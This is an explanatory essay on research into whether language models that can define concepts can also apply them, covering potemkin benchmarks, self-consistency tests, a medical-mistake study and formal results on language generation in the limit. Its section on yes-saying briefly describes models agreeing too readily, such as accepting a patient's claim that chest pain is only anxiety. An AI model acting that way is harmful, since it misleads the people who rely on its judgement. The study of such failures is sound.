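Mancoridis and colleagues added only classification questions. In their conference paper, they write that people show they understand haiku when they can define one and "provide a few examples", but none of the larger keystone sets included an example written by the model. The study therefore does not show whether a model that can define a haiku and write three good ones can be trusted with other tasks involving haiku.

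In the study, generated examples count only as evidence against understanding. A bad example after a good definition is a potemkin. A good example would show understanding only if valid examples were a keystone for models, meaning that any model with a wrong interpretation of the concept would produce a bad example when asked. Mancoridis and colleagues reject this assumption about models' errors for definitions, and they give no reason to think it is safer for examples.

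Producing a valid example doesn't always show that a person understands the concept either. Someone who accepts any three short lines as a haiku might write a 5-7-5 poem by luck. Someone who thinks every haiku must mention a frog will write valid haiku as long as they can choose the subject. A tester can expose this second mistake by adding conditions, such as asking for a haiku about a train with no animals in it. But the tester has to think of the mistake first, which is much easier with people than with models.

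On the benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes in generating or editing examples of the biases it had defined correctly, but it disagreed with the psychologists on 31% of the classification questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash did the reverse in game theory, producing no valid games but classifying 82% of games correctly. These comparisons are weak because the Reddit posts are open to dispute and no model generated more than 11 examples of biases. Even 11 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 24%. Still, anyone who had seen only Claude's examples of biases would have overestimated how often it agreed with the psychologists.

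A tester can learn more by asking for an example that separates the right interpretation of a concept from a wrong one. In the table of haiku interpretations, the tester could ask for a poem that isn't a haiku but that someone who believes in the 5-8-5 pattern would accept as one. *The Counterexample Game* (2026) uses a similar idea with philosophical definitions. A philosopher writes a simple definition of a concept, and a model has to invent a realistic situation that the definition would classify wrongly. Another copy of the model, or a different model, then repairs the definition, and the process repeats. The instructions forbid repairs that merely list exceptions or switch to another concept. A typical example of the concept won't do as a counterexample, because the model needs some grasp of where the concept and the definition differ. People still have to judge whether each counterexample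 works, and in this study the judges were the two researchers and three graduate students in philosophy.

### Would people have done better?

People also misapply definitions they know. The benchmark did not give the same tasks to people who could define the 32 concepts, so it is unknown how much of the 40% is specific to machines.

Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the tasks weren't too hard for people, and they support this with mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. But when asked to complete a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it gave a length that doesn't work, although any length between 5 and 9 would have. It also explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap with "soft" where the poem needed a rhyme for "out", and then correctly said that the two words don't rhyme.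 In another case, a model asked to complete "Further ___" as an anapest, a unit of three syllables with the stress on the last, answered "than before", which makes five syllables.

It is hard to imagine a person who understood the triangle rule making the triangle mistake. But the researchers chose these mistakes because they are odd, so they show that such mistakes happen, not how often. Other tasks in the benchmark would be hard for many people too. Many readers who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would struggle to write 14 lines of regular iambic pentameter about gratitude without using a pronoun. If people took the same tests, the gap between explaining a concept and using it would probably be small for simple classification questions and large for sonnets.

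If people often define a concept correctly and then misapply it, a definition isn't a keystone even for people. The models' failures would then not be potemkins in the formal sense, because a potemkin requires success on a real keystone set. The failures would no longer show that models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, but a buyer who needs valid examples would have the same reason to check for them.

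There is other evidence that a model's ability to define a concept correctly is a poor test of whether it understands the concept. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models would accept definitions of software terms that had been altered to make them wrong. Every model accepted 69 of the false definitions. Both reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, accepted another 78 that at least one simpler model rejected. One of these 78 described a standby component that takes over when a failure occurs, but left out that the failure has to be in the primary component. The paper's explanation is that large models know enough to fill in the missing words and don't treat the omission as an error. A human expert reading quickly might do the same, so some of these mistakes may reflect charitable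 reading more than ignorance. Even so, being able to define a term correctly may not be enough for a model to notice an error in its definition.

### Is it the concept or the syllables?

Some failures may have little to do with the concept. Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words and often don't match the syllables. The model therefore works with tokens rather than sounds or individual letters. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) links this splitting to weaknesses in how models represent the sounds of words. A model could therefore explain correctly what a haiku is and still miscount the syllables in a line.

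Researchers disagree about what a bad rhyme shows. Mancoridis and colleagues treat it as a failure to apply the concept of rhyme, while *Phun-Bench* (2026), a set of tests in Chinese, has models write rhyming sentences to measure their understanding of sounds. Either problem could produce a bad rhyme, and examining a model's internal activity can help distinguish them. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation* fits a simple statistical formula that predicts the number of syllables in a word from this activity. If the formula were accurate for a model that still wrote bad haiku, missing information about syllables would be a less likely explanation.

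However, this objection applies to only a small part of the benchmark. Only four of the 32 concepts depend on sound (the haiku, the Shakespearean sonnet, the slant rhyme and the anapest), along with a few of the added conditions, such as starting with a one-syllable word. Difficulty with syllables can't explain the invalid examples in game theory, where models failed most. Errors in arithmetic are a more plausible explanation there, and the published results can't rule them out.

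### Do newer models still have the gap?

The seven models in the main experiment are old by the standards of late 2026, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the benchmark with models released in 2026. Current models are far more capable, so the failure rates are not estimates for them.

*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes models that explain a principle perfectly but can't reliably apply it, and attributes this to how language models are built. On this account, models learn separate patterns from text for explaining a principle and for applying it, and nothing automatically connects the two. The potemkin benchmark can't confirm this explanation because it records only the models' answers. If the explanation is correct, the gap between explaining and applying should persist in newer models of the same general design.

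The early evidence on reasoning models was mixed. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model among the seven, made somewhat fewer classification mistakes than DeepSeek-V3, from the same company, and did about equally well in generation. But R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, while V3 failed 36%.

Two studies from 2026 test the gap in other areas. *InvestPhilBench* asks models to apply the methods of well-known investors. Models could describe the checks that Warren Buffett makes before buying a company, but were worse at applying them in the right order and at recognising when a failed check should end the evaluation. Weaker models' scores dropped sharply when questions moved from knowing a method to using it. The strongest models avoided this drop, but there was still a gap between their overall scores and a separate measure of how they applied the method.

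*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) compares how often an older and a newer OpenAI model described a correct strategy and how often they carried one out, in a simulated market where competing firms choose their positions. Over five versions of the experiment, GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in about 27% of 135 cases and carried one out in only one. GPT-5-mini described a correct strategy about as often, but carried one out in about 15% of cases.

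The newer model was much better at acting but no better at explaining. In one version, its two success rates were both 25.9%. The researchers describe this as fully closing the gap, but their table still lists a gap of 14.8% for that version. This is probably because the gap counts cases in which GPT-5-mini described a correct strategy but acted wrongly, while in an equal number of cases it acted correctly without being able to describe what it should do. Equal averages can hide both kinds of failure, so a tester has to compare case by case to find out whether a model's explanations predict its examples.

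## Do models agree with the examples they have produced?

Models usually agree with the examples they have produced. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models, which confirmed 94% of the single examples they had written but only 80% of their lists of examples. Agreement is limited evidence of understanding, because a model that misunderstands a concept can write a bad example and then approve it.

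### What disagreement proves

A tester asks a model for an example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, or for something that is not an example. The tester then starts a new conversation, in which the model has no record of the request, and asks whether the output is a slant rhyme. Generator-evaluator agreement is how often the model's second answer matches the original request. Nobody needs to know the right answer, so a program can run thousands of these tests without human graders.

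Suppose a model offers "bridge" and "grudge" as a slant rhyme and then denies that they are one. Exactly one of its two answers is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If the model confirms the pair instead, its answers are either both right or both wrong. For example, a model that confuses slant rhymes with full rhymes might offer "cat" and "hat" and then approve them. Disagreement proves an error only if the concept has a sharp boundary, since a model could reasonably answer either way about a borderline case.

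A model's agreement with its own examples can also fall because the model has become better at judging them. For example, if 20 of every 100 haiku a model writes are invalid and it approves all 100, its agreement is 100%. If it learns to judge haiku perfectly but writes them no better, it rejects the 20 invalid ones and its agreement falls to 80%. Judging and writing can improve at different speeds. *UQ* (2025), a study of how models handle unsolved questions, reports that models' ability to check answers to hard questions grew faster than their ability to produce them, although the trend was noisy.

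The test is also limited to the examples a model happens to write. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, use the question "What's an example of a noble gas?" A good judge should accept all seven correct answers, but a model is unlikely to say oganesson as often as helium. If a model always said helium and always approved it, it would have perfect agreement, but the tester would learn nothing about the other six gases. *RankAlign* (2025) therefore takes a range of answers and compares how likely the model is to give each one with how likely it is to accept it. Rodriguez and colleagues also correct for how common an answer is by subtracting the log probability the model assigns to that answer when asked for a wrong one.

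### Early measurements

In September 2023, ChatGPT correctly gave 15 as the answer to 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15 was true or false. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) opens with this example and measures this kind of inconsistency on six tasks, including arithmetic, trivia and rewriting a sentence in a given style.

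A model could get a perfect score by approving everything, so for three of the tasks they asked for correct answers in some cases and incorrect ones in others. They counted the model as consistent only if it later approved the answers it had given as correct and rejected those it had given as incorrect. For the other three tasks, the model had to choose between two options in random order. In either design, a model that guessed would be consistent about half the time.

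GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time, compared with 79.1% for GPT-3.5 and 59.9% for Alpaca-30B, a smaller open model. The averages for the two GPT models leave out a task about harmful questions because they gave the same stock reply every time. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on trivia but only 52.0% when it had to write as a character whose beliefs conflicted with the topic, such as a gun control advocate describing the benefits of the right to bear arms.

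Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-30B on only those of its own answers that it had judged consistently. After three rounds, its agreement on arithmetic rose from 62.9% to 96.5%, but the accuracy of its answers rose only from 66.8% to 72.7%. Accuracy improved on average across the six tasks, but the arithmetic result shows that training can raise a model's agreement with itself much faster than its accuracy.

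West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, hypothesized that people almost always need to understand a kind of work before they can produce expert examples of it, while models can learn to produce it without that understanding. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people at writing answers and at choosing the right answer from several options, using tasks from 13 language datasets. At least one of the models did better than people at writing and worse at choosing on ten of the datasets, including seven where both models did.

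The models' accuracy depended heavily on what the wrong options were. GPT-4 picked the right summary of a document 100% of the time when the alternatives were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they contained subtle errors. Some of this drop may reflect GPT-4's preference for its own style, because it had written the subtly wrong summaries and people had written the right ones.

In a second experiment, the models wrote a passage and then answered questions about it, often wrongly. West and colleagues assumed, without testing, that people could answer such questions about their own writing. Some errors in a smaller set of examples are also debatable. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends building a house and then answered that the plumbing went in after the walls, the order its story suggests. The researchers marked this wrong because plumbing normally goes in first.

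The pattern changed when the requests had exact conditions, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the tenth. GPT-4 was often better at judging whether its attempt met these conditions than at meeting them. A model's check of its own work may therefore be more useful for requests with exact conditions than for open-ended writing.

### Stable mistakes or conflicting ideas?

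To find out why models can define a concept correctly but misapply it, Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models agree with their own examples. A model might have a wrong but stable idea of the concept, or it might use different ideas on different occasions. The researchers asked nine models for five instances and five non-instances of each of 32 concepts, then had each model classify its own 320 outputs. A model that classified every output as an instance would contradict itself on every non-instance, so it would do no better than chance.

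A second, automated test began with questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. When a model answered a question correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them and then graded its answers in a separate query. Each model also inserted a subtle error into its answers and graded the altered versions, to catch models that marked every answer correct.

As with classification errors, the researchers published doubled rates of disagreement. The table gives the rates without the doubling.

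| Model | Disagreed about its own examples | Gave its own answers an unexpected grade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.5% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.5% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 | 9.5% | 41% |
| o1-mini | 8% | 33% |
| o3-mini | 1.5% | 33% |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.5% | 41% |
| All models | 11% | 31% |

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models have conflicting ideas of the same concept. When models judge their own examples, the evidence for this is strong for only two of the nine models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These two account for about 62% of the disagreement in the first column, and the other seven were inconsistent only 5.5% of the time on average. In game theory, Claude contradicted its own classification of an example 52% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

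Agreement was also a poor guide to which models wrote valid examples. When the examples had to meet added conditions, Claude had made the fewest mistakes and Qwen2-VL the most, yet Qwen2-VL disagreed with itself far less often than Claude did. Qwen2-VL may have approved many of its own bad examples, or it may have written good ones once the added conditions were gone, but the agreement score would be the same either way.

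The two columns rank the models quite differently. Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely disagreed with its own examples but did worst at grading its own answers, while Claude was the most consistent grader. So if a model agrees with itself on one kind of task, that is only weak evidence that it will on another.

### How much misunderstanding does the grading test prove?

Mancoridis and colleagues describe the grading test's result, 0.62 on the doubled scale, as a lower bound on how often models misunderstand. If a model rejects its own answer, it misunderstood something either when it gave a wrong answer or when it graded a right one. The test misses cases where the model gives a wrong answer and then approves it, so the true rate of misunderstanding should be at least as high as the rate of disagreement.

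In one example, Claude wrote a question about how you would be related to someone whose father's grandfather was the brother of your mother's grandfather. It answered that you would be third cousins, but did not agree with that answer when grading it. The answer was right, because the great-grandchildren of two brothers are third cousins, so the mistake was in the grading.

However, the argument supports a bound of 31%, not the doubled figure of 62%. It shows that at least one thing went wrong each time a model disagreed with itself, which happened in 31% of cases.

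Some errors don't come from misunderstanding the concept. A model might make an arithmetic slip, or it might fail to insert the error the researchers asked for. In the second case, the model would be right to approve the unchanged answer, but the scoring would count this as a disagreement.

### Single examples, invalid examples and lists

Mancoridis and Hitzig built a broader set of 12 tests and ran it on models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which date from late 2025. Each model first named the concept behind a benchmark question, and the tests then used that concept. The results cover 491 concepts and 3,951 test instances.

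The twelve tests fall into three groups. In two tests, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that a different option becomes correct, and then tries to solve it. In four, it writes an answer with an explanation that is meant to be right, wrong or incomplete, and then judges what it wrote. In the other six, it gives examples, non-examples, attributes or properties of a concept.

A model that guesses will agree with itself more often on a yes-or-no question than on a question with five options, so the researchers corrected each score for chance:

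*corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

For lists of examples, the observed agreement was 0.80 and the agreement expected by chance was 0.50, so the chance-corrected score is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| What the model tried to write | Confirmed when asked afresh | Corrected for chance |
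|---|---|---|
| One valid example | 94% | 0.89 |
| One invalid example | 83% | 0.67 |
| A list of valid examples | 80% | 0.60 |
| A correct answer with an incomplete explanation | 46% | −0.08 |

A model is less likely to approve a list than a single example because it has to approve every item. If it approved each item 94% of the time, independently of the others, it would approve a list of four only 78% of the time. The lower figure for lists therefore doesn't show that models understand concepts less well when they write lists.

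The instructions may also have lowered agreement. They include three sample answers, and the first gives "rose, sunflower, daisy" as examples of the concept "tulip". A model that copied this pattern would list things related to the concept instead of instances of it, and could then correctly reject its own list.

Models varied widely around the average for invalid examples. Mistral Large confirmed only 28% of its invalid examples, which is much worse than guessing. It may have written valid examples by mistake, or it may have misread the later question, which asked whether the text was "an invalid example" of the concept. Some people would also be unsure whether to answer yes or no to that question.

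### Does consistency make a model safer?

Many automated systems have a model review its own work, so a developer might prefer a model that applies the same standard when producing work and when judging it. Mancoridis and Hitzig used a collection of medical mistakes to check whether more consistent models were also more reliable.

The mistakes come from *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025), which simulated consultations in which one model played the doctor and another the patient. In one, the doctor said a proposed antidepressant had no major interactions with the patient's other medicines, although the patient took ibuprofen and the combination can cause gut bleeding. The researchers turned each mistake into a short message from a patient and kept it if GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro made the same mistake in reply. Medical experts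 checked a sample and confirmed 211 distinct mistakes. Another model then judged whether each tested model repeated them.

Mancoridis and Hitzig sorted the mistakes by medical concept, such as asthma or bleeding risk. For each model and concept, they compared the share of mistakes the model repeated with its average agreement on the 12 tests, holding its accuracy on medical exam questions constant. Across 440 model-concept pairs, models with higher agreement repeated a larger share of the mistakes (coefficient 1.116, p = 0.036 after allowing for similarities within each model and each concept). For example, if one model repeats 60% of the mistakes, a model with the same exam accuracy and agreement 0.2 higher would be expected to repeat about 65%.

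When the researchers compared each model only with itself, the coefficient for this link fell to 0.147, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A hospital therefore couldn't use these scores to find the medical topics where its chosen model was most likely to make mistakes.

The result comes from comparing only nine or ten models, which also differ in training, size and answering style. Because the data are observational, they can't show that consistency causes mistakes. The way mistakes were selected may also have affected the result, because a mistake entered the collection only if GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, or both, had failed, and both models are in the comparison.

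Much of the result depends on the test of incomplete explanations. Without it, the coefficient falls to 0.617 and is no longer statistically significant under the stricter calculation (p = 0.236). Differences in thoroughness may explain this. A thorough model might write a full explanation when asked for an incomplete one, correctly judge it to be complete, and lose a point for consistency. Its thoroughness would also help it avoid the medical mistake of leaving out a warning or a follow-up step. Lower thoroughness, rather than consistency itself, would then explain why consistent models repeat more mistakes. The study did not test this possibility.

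### Do the models just say yes?

In 10 of the 12 tests, "yes" is the answer that counts as agreement, even for invalid examples, because the model is asked whether the example is invalid. A model that always said yes would have perfect agreement on all 10. The correction for chance wouldn't fix this, because it assumes that a model without a real judgement says yes only half the time. A model that agrees too readily might accept a patient's suggestion that chest pain is only anxiety, which could help explain the medical result. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that separating consistency from a tendency to say yes needs more work.

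GPT-4o's results fit this explanation. It disagreed with itself on 32% of its outputs in the 2025 test of examples, where half of the expected answers were "no". In the 2026 tests, where the expected answer was nearly always "yes", it had almost perfect agreement on several of the tests about examples and properties. But the two studies also used different concepts and wording, so the contrast is only suggestive.

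Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o, to classify legal texts and varied only the form of the question. In English, changing a neutral choice between two labels into a yes-or-no question increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. Four of the five models also said "no" more often than expected when asked whether they *disagreed* with a label, although "no" then meant accepting it. If models had the same tendency when judging their own examples, the 2026 tests would underestimate their agreement. However, Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish, and the tendency may not carry over from legal classification to other tasks.

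A habit of always saying yes also cannot explain all the results, because the models said yes to only 46% of the questions about incomplete explanations. A weaker tendency to say yes could still have raised the other scores. Testers could check for this by asking about every output in two separate conversations, once whether it is a valid example and once whether it is invalid. A model would pass only if it answered yes to one question and no to the other, so a model that always said yes would fail. A model that mistakes full rhymes for slant rhymes could still pass, and a person or a program would have to check the rhymes themselves to catch the mistake.

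## Can a system produce valid examples without knowing what the concept is?

A system can produce valid examples without knowing what the concept is, at least in a mathematical model of learning. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game in which a learner sees members of an unknown set and has to produce new ones. The paper proves that a learner can always reach a point after which all its examples are valid, even when no learner could reliably identify the set.

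### The game

The game has two players, an adversary and a learner, who share a list of candidate sets. The list can be endless, but it must be countable, which means that every set has a numbered place on it. Every set is infinite, so the learner cannot run out of new members to give. The adversary secretly picks one set as the target and shows only its members, one at a time. It can show them in any order and repeat them, but every member must eventually appear. Nobody tells the learner whether its answers are right.

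Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare two tasks.

- **Naming.** After each example, the learner says which set on the list it thinks is the target. It succeeds if, from some step on, it is always right.
- **Generating.** After each example, the learner gives one item. It succeeds if, from some step on, the item is always a member of the target that the adversary has not yet shown.

Early mistakes don't matter in either task, and the learner does not have to know when it has stopped making them. The target represents the concept. A learner that can identify the target has the correct interpretation in the sense of Mancoridis and colleagues, because it can tell whether any item is an instance.

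Mark Gold introduced the naming task in 1967 and proved that for some quite simple lists, no learner can succeed. One example is the list of all regular languages (the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise). In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which lists allow naming. They include every finite list but few interesting infinite ones.

### A learner that is always right

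*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) illustrates the difference between producing valid examples and identifying the concept with a list of candidate sets. The list contains the set of all integers and, for each integer *i*, the set of integers from −*i* upward. For example, *i* = 2 gives −2, −1, 0, 1 and so on, while *i* = −5 gives 5, 6, 7 and so on.

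A learner that always outputs one more than the largest number it has seen will output 10 after 4, −1 and 9. Every candidate that contains 9 also contains 10, and the adversary can't have shown 10 because 9 is the largest number so far. The learner is therefore right at every step, whatever the target and the order of the examples. But it never learns which set is the target, and it would output 10 whether the target started at −1, started at −1,000 or had no starting point.

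A cleverer learner could not reliably name the target either, because the adversary can defeat any learner in stages.

1. It shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner names "from 0 upward". The learner has to do this eventually, because if the adversary continued in this way forever, that set would be the target.
2. It shows −1 and at least one new higher number, then keeps counting upward until the learner names "from −1 upward".
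3. It does the same with −2, then −3, and so on.

The learner fails even with unlimited computing power. If it never makes the expected guess at some stage, the adversary keeps counting upward, and the learner fails to name that stage's set. If it makes every expected guess, the adversary eventually shows every integer. The target is then the set of all integers, and the learner has named a wrong set infinitely many times.

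Naming fails here because the candidates don't meet Angluin's condition, which requires each candidate to have a finite group of members that are not all contained in any smaller candidate inside it. For "from −2 upward", the number −2 is enough, because every candidate that contains −2 also contains all the integers above it. The set of all integers has no such group, because for any finite group of integers, the candidate that starts at the smallest of them contains the whole group but not every integer.

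If the list did not include the set of all integers, the learner could easily name the target by always guessing the set that starts at the smallest number shown so far. It would be right as soon as the adversary showed the target's smallest member. With the set of all integers back on the list, the same learner would still eventually name every other target correctly.

### Why generating is always possible

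In the integer example, some number is always safe, whatever the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem also covers lists of candidates where no answer is safe. Suppose each candidate is an evenly spaced sequence that goes up forever, plus a finite number of strays. The target might be 10, 20, 30 and so on, plus 3 and 47. All the numbers shown so far could be strays, so no further number belongs to every candidate that fits them.

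A learner can still succeed by taking the two largest numbers shown and adding the gap between them to the larger one. After 3 and 47, it produces 91, which is wrong. But once the adversary has shown 50 and 70, the two largest numbers will always be multiples of ten, so the learner's answers will be too.

That trick works only for this kind of list. A more general approach would be to go through the candidates in order and keep each one until an example contradicts it. This fails if a larger set that contains the target comes earlier on the list. If the target is "from 5 upward" and "all integers" comes first, no example will contradict "all integers", and the learner may keep offering −3.

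Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm avoids this by preferring smaller sets. A candidate is *consistent* if it contains everything the adversary has shown so far. A consistent candidate is *critical* if it is a subset of every consistent candidate before it on the list. At step *t*, the learner finds the last critical candidate among the first *t* on the list. It then outputs the first member of that set, in some fixed order, that the adversary has not shown.

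Suppose the list begins with the set of all integers, followed by the sets of integers from 0 upward, from −1 upward, from 1 upward, from −2 upward and from 2 upward. Suppose also that the fixed order of the integers is 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on, and that the target is "from 1 upward".

| Step | Shown so far | Latest critical candidate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | All integers | 0 (wrong) |
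| 2 | 2, 1 | From 0 upward | 0 (wrong) |
| 3 | 2, 1, 3 | From 0 upward | 0 (wrong) |
| 4 | 2, 1, 3, 4 | From 1 upward | 5 (right) |

At step 3 the learner also considers "from −1 upward". That set is consistent but not critical, because it doesn't lie inside the earlier set "from 0 upward". From step 4 on, every output is valid.

The target always becomes critical eventually, because only a finite number of candidates come before it on the list. If one of them lacks a member of the target, the adversary must eventually show that member, which makes the candidate permanently inconsistent. Once this has happened to every such candidate, the earlier candidates that are still consistent all contain the whole target, so the target is critical from then on.

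By definition, if two candidates are critical, the later one is a subset of the earlier one. So once the target is critical and the learner has looked far enough down the list to reach it, the learner uses either the target or a subset of it. Every member of that candidate is a valid example, and because the candidate is infinite, the learner can always give a new one.

The learner cannot detect when it has reached this point. If the target is the set of all integers, the algorithm can keep switching between candidates forever, even though all its outputs are valid. The algorithm also has to check whether one infinite set lies inside another, which a computer can't always do. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore give a second version that compares longer and longer finite parts of the sets.

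The theorem requires a countable list. *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (2025) gives two uncountable collections that are each easy to generate from on their own. In the first, every set contains all the integers from some point upward and may contain any others, so a learner that counts up from 0 will eventually always be right. In the second, every set contains all the negative integers and may contain any others, so the learner can count down from −1. But if the target may come from either collection, no learner can guarantee success.

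### Which request would expose the learner?

A tester who only asks for new members will never discover that the learner that adds one to the largest number doesn't know the concept. Adding a condition, such as asking for a number above a million, may not help, because every candidate contains such numbers and the learner can easily produce one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove a similar result for prompts, where the adversary supplies the beginning of a string and the learner has to complete it. Generating is still always possible if every candidate contains arbitrarily long completions of each prompt.

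A request for a member below −50 is harder because some candidates have none. The simple learner fails, but a slightly better one could infer from the request that the target has such a member. It could then answer −51, which must belong to any target with a member below −50. To avoid revealing that such a member exists, the tester has to ask for a member below −50 or a statement that there is none. This is equivalent to asking whether −51 belongs to the target.

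If the adversary has shown only 3, 8 and 5, no learner can know the answer. If a learner answered every such question correctly from some step on, it could use its answers to name the target, and no learner can do that for every target on this list. A wrong answer at this stage may therefore be due more to missing information than to a poor grasp of the examples.

Asking about −51 is fairer after the adversary has shown −60. Every candidate that contains −60 also contains −51, so the answer now follows from the examples. The simple learner still can't answer, because its rule uses only the largest number. To test whether a system has understood its examples, a tester should look for questions like this, which can be answered from the examples but not by the system's usual way of producing new ones.

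Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a similar case with strings of the letters *a* and *b*. Two candidate languages both contain every string that starts with *a*. One also contains the odd-length strings that start with *b*, and the other contains the even-length ones. A learner that has seen only strings starting with *a* can produce more of them forever, but if asked to complete a string that starts with *b*, it can only guess whether the length should be odd or even. No fixed number of examples prevents this, because the adversary choosing them can hold back the strings that start with *b* indefinitely.

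### Validity against breadth

A learner's examples can all be valid and still cover very little of the target. Suppose the target is "from 1 upward" and the adversary shows 1, 10, 2, 100, 3, 1,000 and so on. The learner that adds one to the largest number outputs 2, 11, 101, 1,001 and so on, which covers only six of the first million members. The general algorithm has a similar weakness, because it may keep moving to smaller and smaller sets to avoid invalid examples. Researchers call the share of the target that a learner can produce its breadth.

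Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, ask whether a learner can eventually produce every unseen member of the target and nothing else. In their main setting, the examples are drawn at random from the target rather than chosen by an adversary. They prove that no learner in a large class of generators can do this on any list that does not allow naming. The class includes any program that writes one token at a time, as language models do.

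If a generator had full breadth, so that it could produce exactly the members of the target concept, it would be possible to name the concept. Someone could compare what the generator can produce with each candidate concept in turn and find the one that matches. This requires a way to check whether the generator could ever produce a given item, and Kalavasis and colleagues show that such a check exists for programs that write token by token.

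Charikar and Pabbaraju prove a similar result for the integer example without that requirement. Their learner must eventually be able to stop looking at examples and list the rest of the target with only finitely many mistakes. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner's planned list has only finitely many entries below 0. It then shows −1 and continues in stages as before. The target is the set of all integers, but at every stage the learner's plan leaves out infinitely many of them.

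A learner can sometimes even produce every member of the target without knowing which set it is. Charikar and Pabbaraju describe another list, which contains the set of all integers and, for each integer, the set of all integers except that one. A learner can ignore the examples and output 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on, eventually producing every member of the target with at most one mistake. But no learner can reliably identify the target, because a finite number of examples can never show that every integer is included.

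Negative examples remove the conflict between validity and breadth. Gold showed that if the adversary must also show non-members, labelled as such, a learner can identify the target from any countable list of candidates. It can then produce every member of the target. Going through the candidates in order now works because each wrong candidate, even one that is too large, will eventually conflict with some example. In the integer game, learning that −6 is not a member rules out the set of all integers and every set that starts at −6 or lower.

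Kalavasis and colleagues see this as evidence that human feedback after a model's initial training can reduce false output without narrowing the model's range. That seems plausible, but the proof works only if each wrong candidate is eventually refuted by an example. Feedback on a real model is limited and may not reach every mistake.

Partial breadth is possible without negative examples. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, put the target's members in a fixed order and measure what share of the first *N* the learner ever produces. If *O* is the set of members it produces and *K* the target, the lower density is

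*lim inf (N → ∞) of |O ∩ {first N members of K}| / N*

The lower density is roughly the lowest level to which the share keeps returning as *N* grows, and the upper density is the highest. No learner can guarantee more than 1/2 for either density, because the adversary can always show the earliest member that neither player has used yet.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm can have a density of zero. Kleinberg and Wei construct an algorithm whose lower density is always at least 1/8, and show that a learner can guarantee an upper density as close to 1/2 as desired. They did not try to find the best possible lower density. Allowing some mistakes creates further trade-offs. According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), for every combination of error rate and density there is a list on which a learner can achieve that combination but nothing stricter.

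Kleinberg and Wei also studied the sets that an algorithm draws its examples from. They found an algorithm that uses exactly the right set infinitely often and eventually stops producing invalid examples. On some lists, however, any algorithm that eventually draws only from sets inside the target must keep returning to sets that cover a tiny share of it, so it can't settle on the right set.

### How many examples, and how much memory?

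The theorem guarantees eventual success but doesn't limit how many examples that takes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that for a finite list of candidates, some fixed number of different examples is always enough for generating. No fixed number is always enough for naming the concept, even with two candidates. If the candidates are the whole numbers and the even numbers, the adversary can show any number of even numbers, which fit both, before showing an odd one.

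Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, studied how many examples a learner may need to see before it can generate valid new ones. The number needed is one more than the largest finite overlap between candidate sets. If two candidates share exactly 1,000 members and the adversary shows those first, the learner cannot tell which set the next example should come from.

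A learner may need an enormous number of examples, even for simple sets. Consider strings made from ten symbols, numbered 1 to 10. In one set, each odd-numbered symbol appears at most once and each even-numbered symbol at least once. In the other, the conditions are reversed. Both sets are infinite, but they share only the strings that use every symbol exactly once. There are 3,628,800 of these, so a learner may need 3,628,801 examples.

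For regular languages, the number of examples needed can grow far faster. Arenas and colleagues' construction includes a list of eight regular languages for which a learner needs more than 2^256 examples, a 78-digit number. For context-free languages, the sets of strings that grammars with nested phrases can describe, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient number from any two grammars. The researchers show how to turn any computer program into two grammars whose sets share exactly 2^*t* strings if the program stops after *t* steps. An algorithm that calculated a sufficient number could therefore tell whether any program ever stops, which is known to be impossible. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) extends this result to examples that contain errors.

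These are worst cases. Arenas and colleagues point out that generating may still be practical if the sets that come up in real use have small overlaps. In the integer example, a single number is enough.

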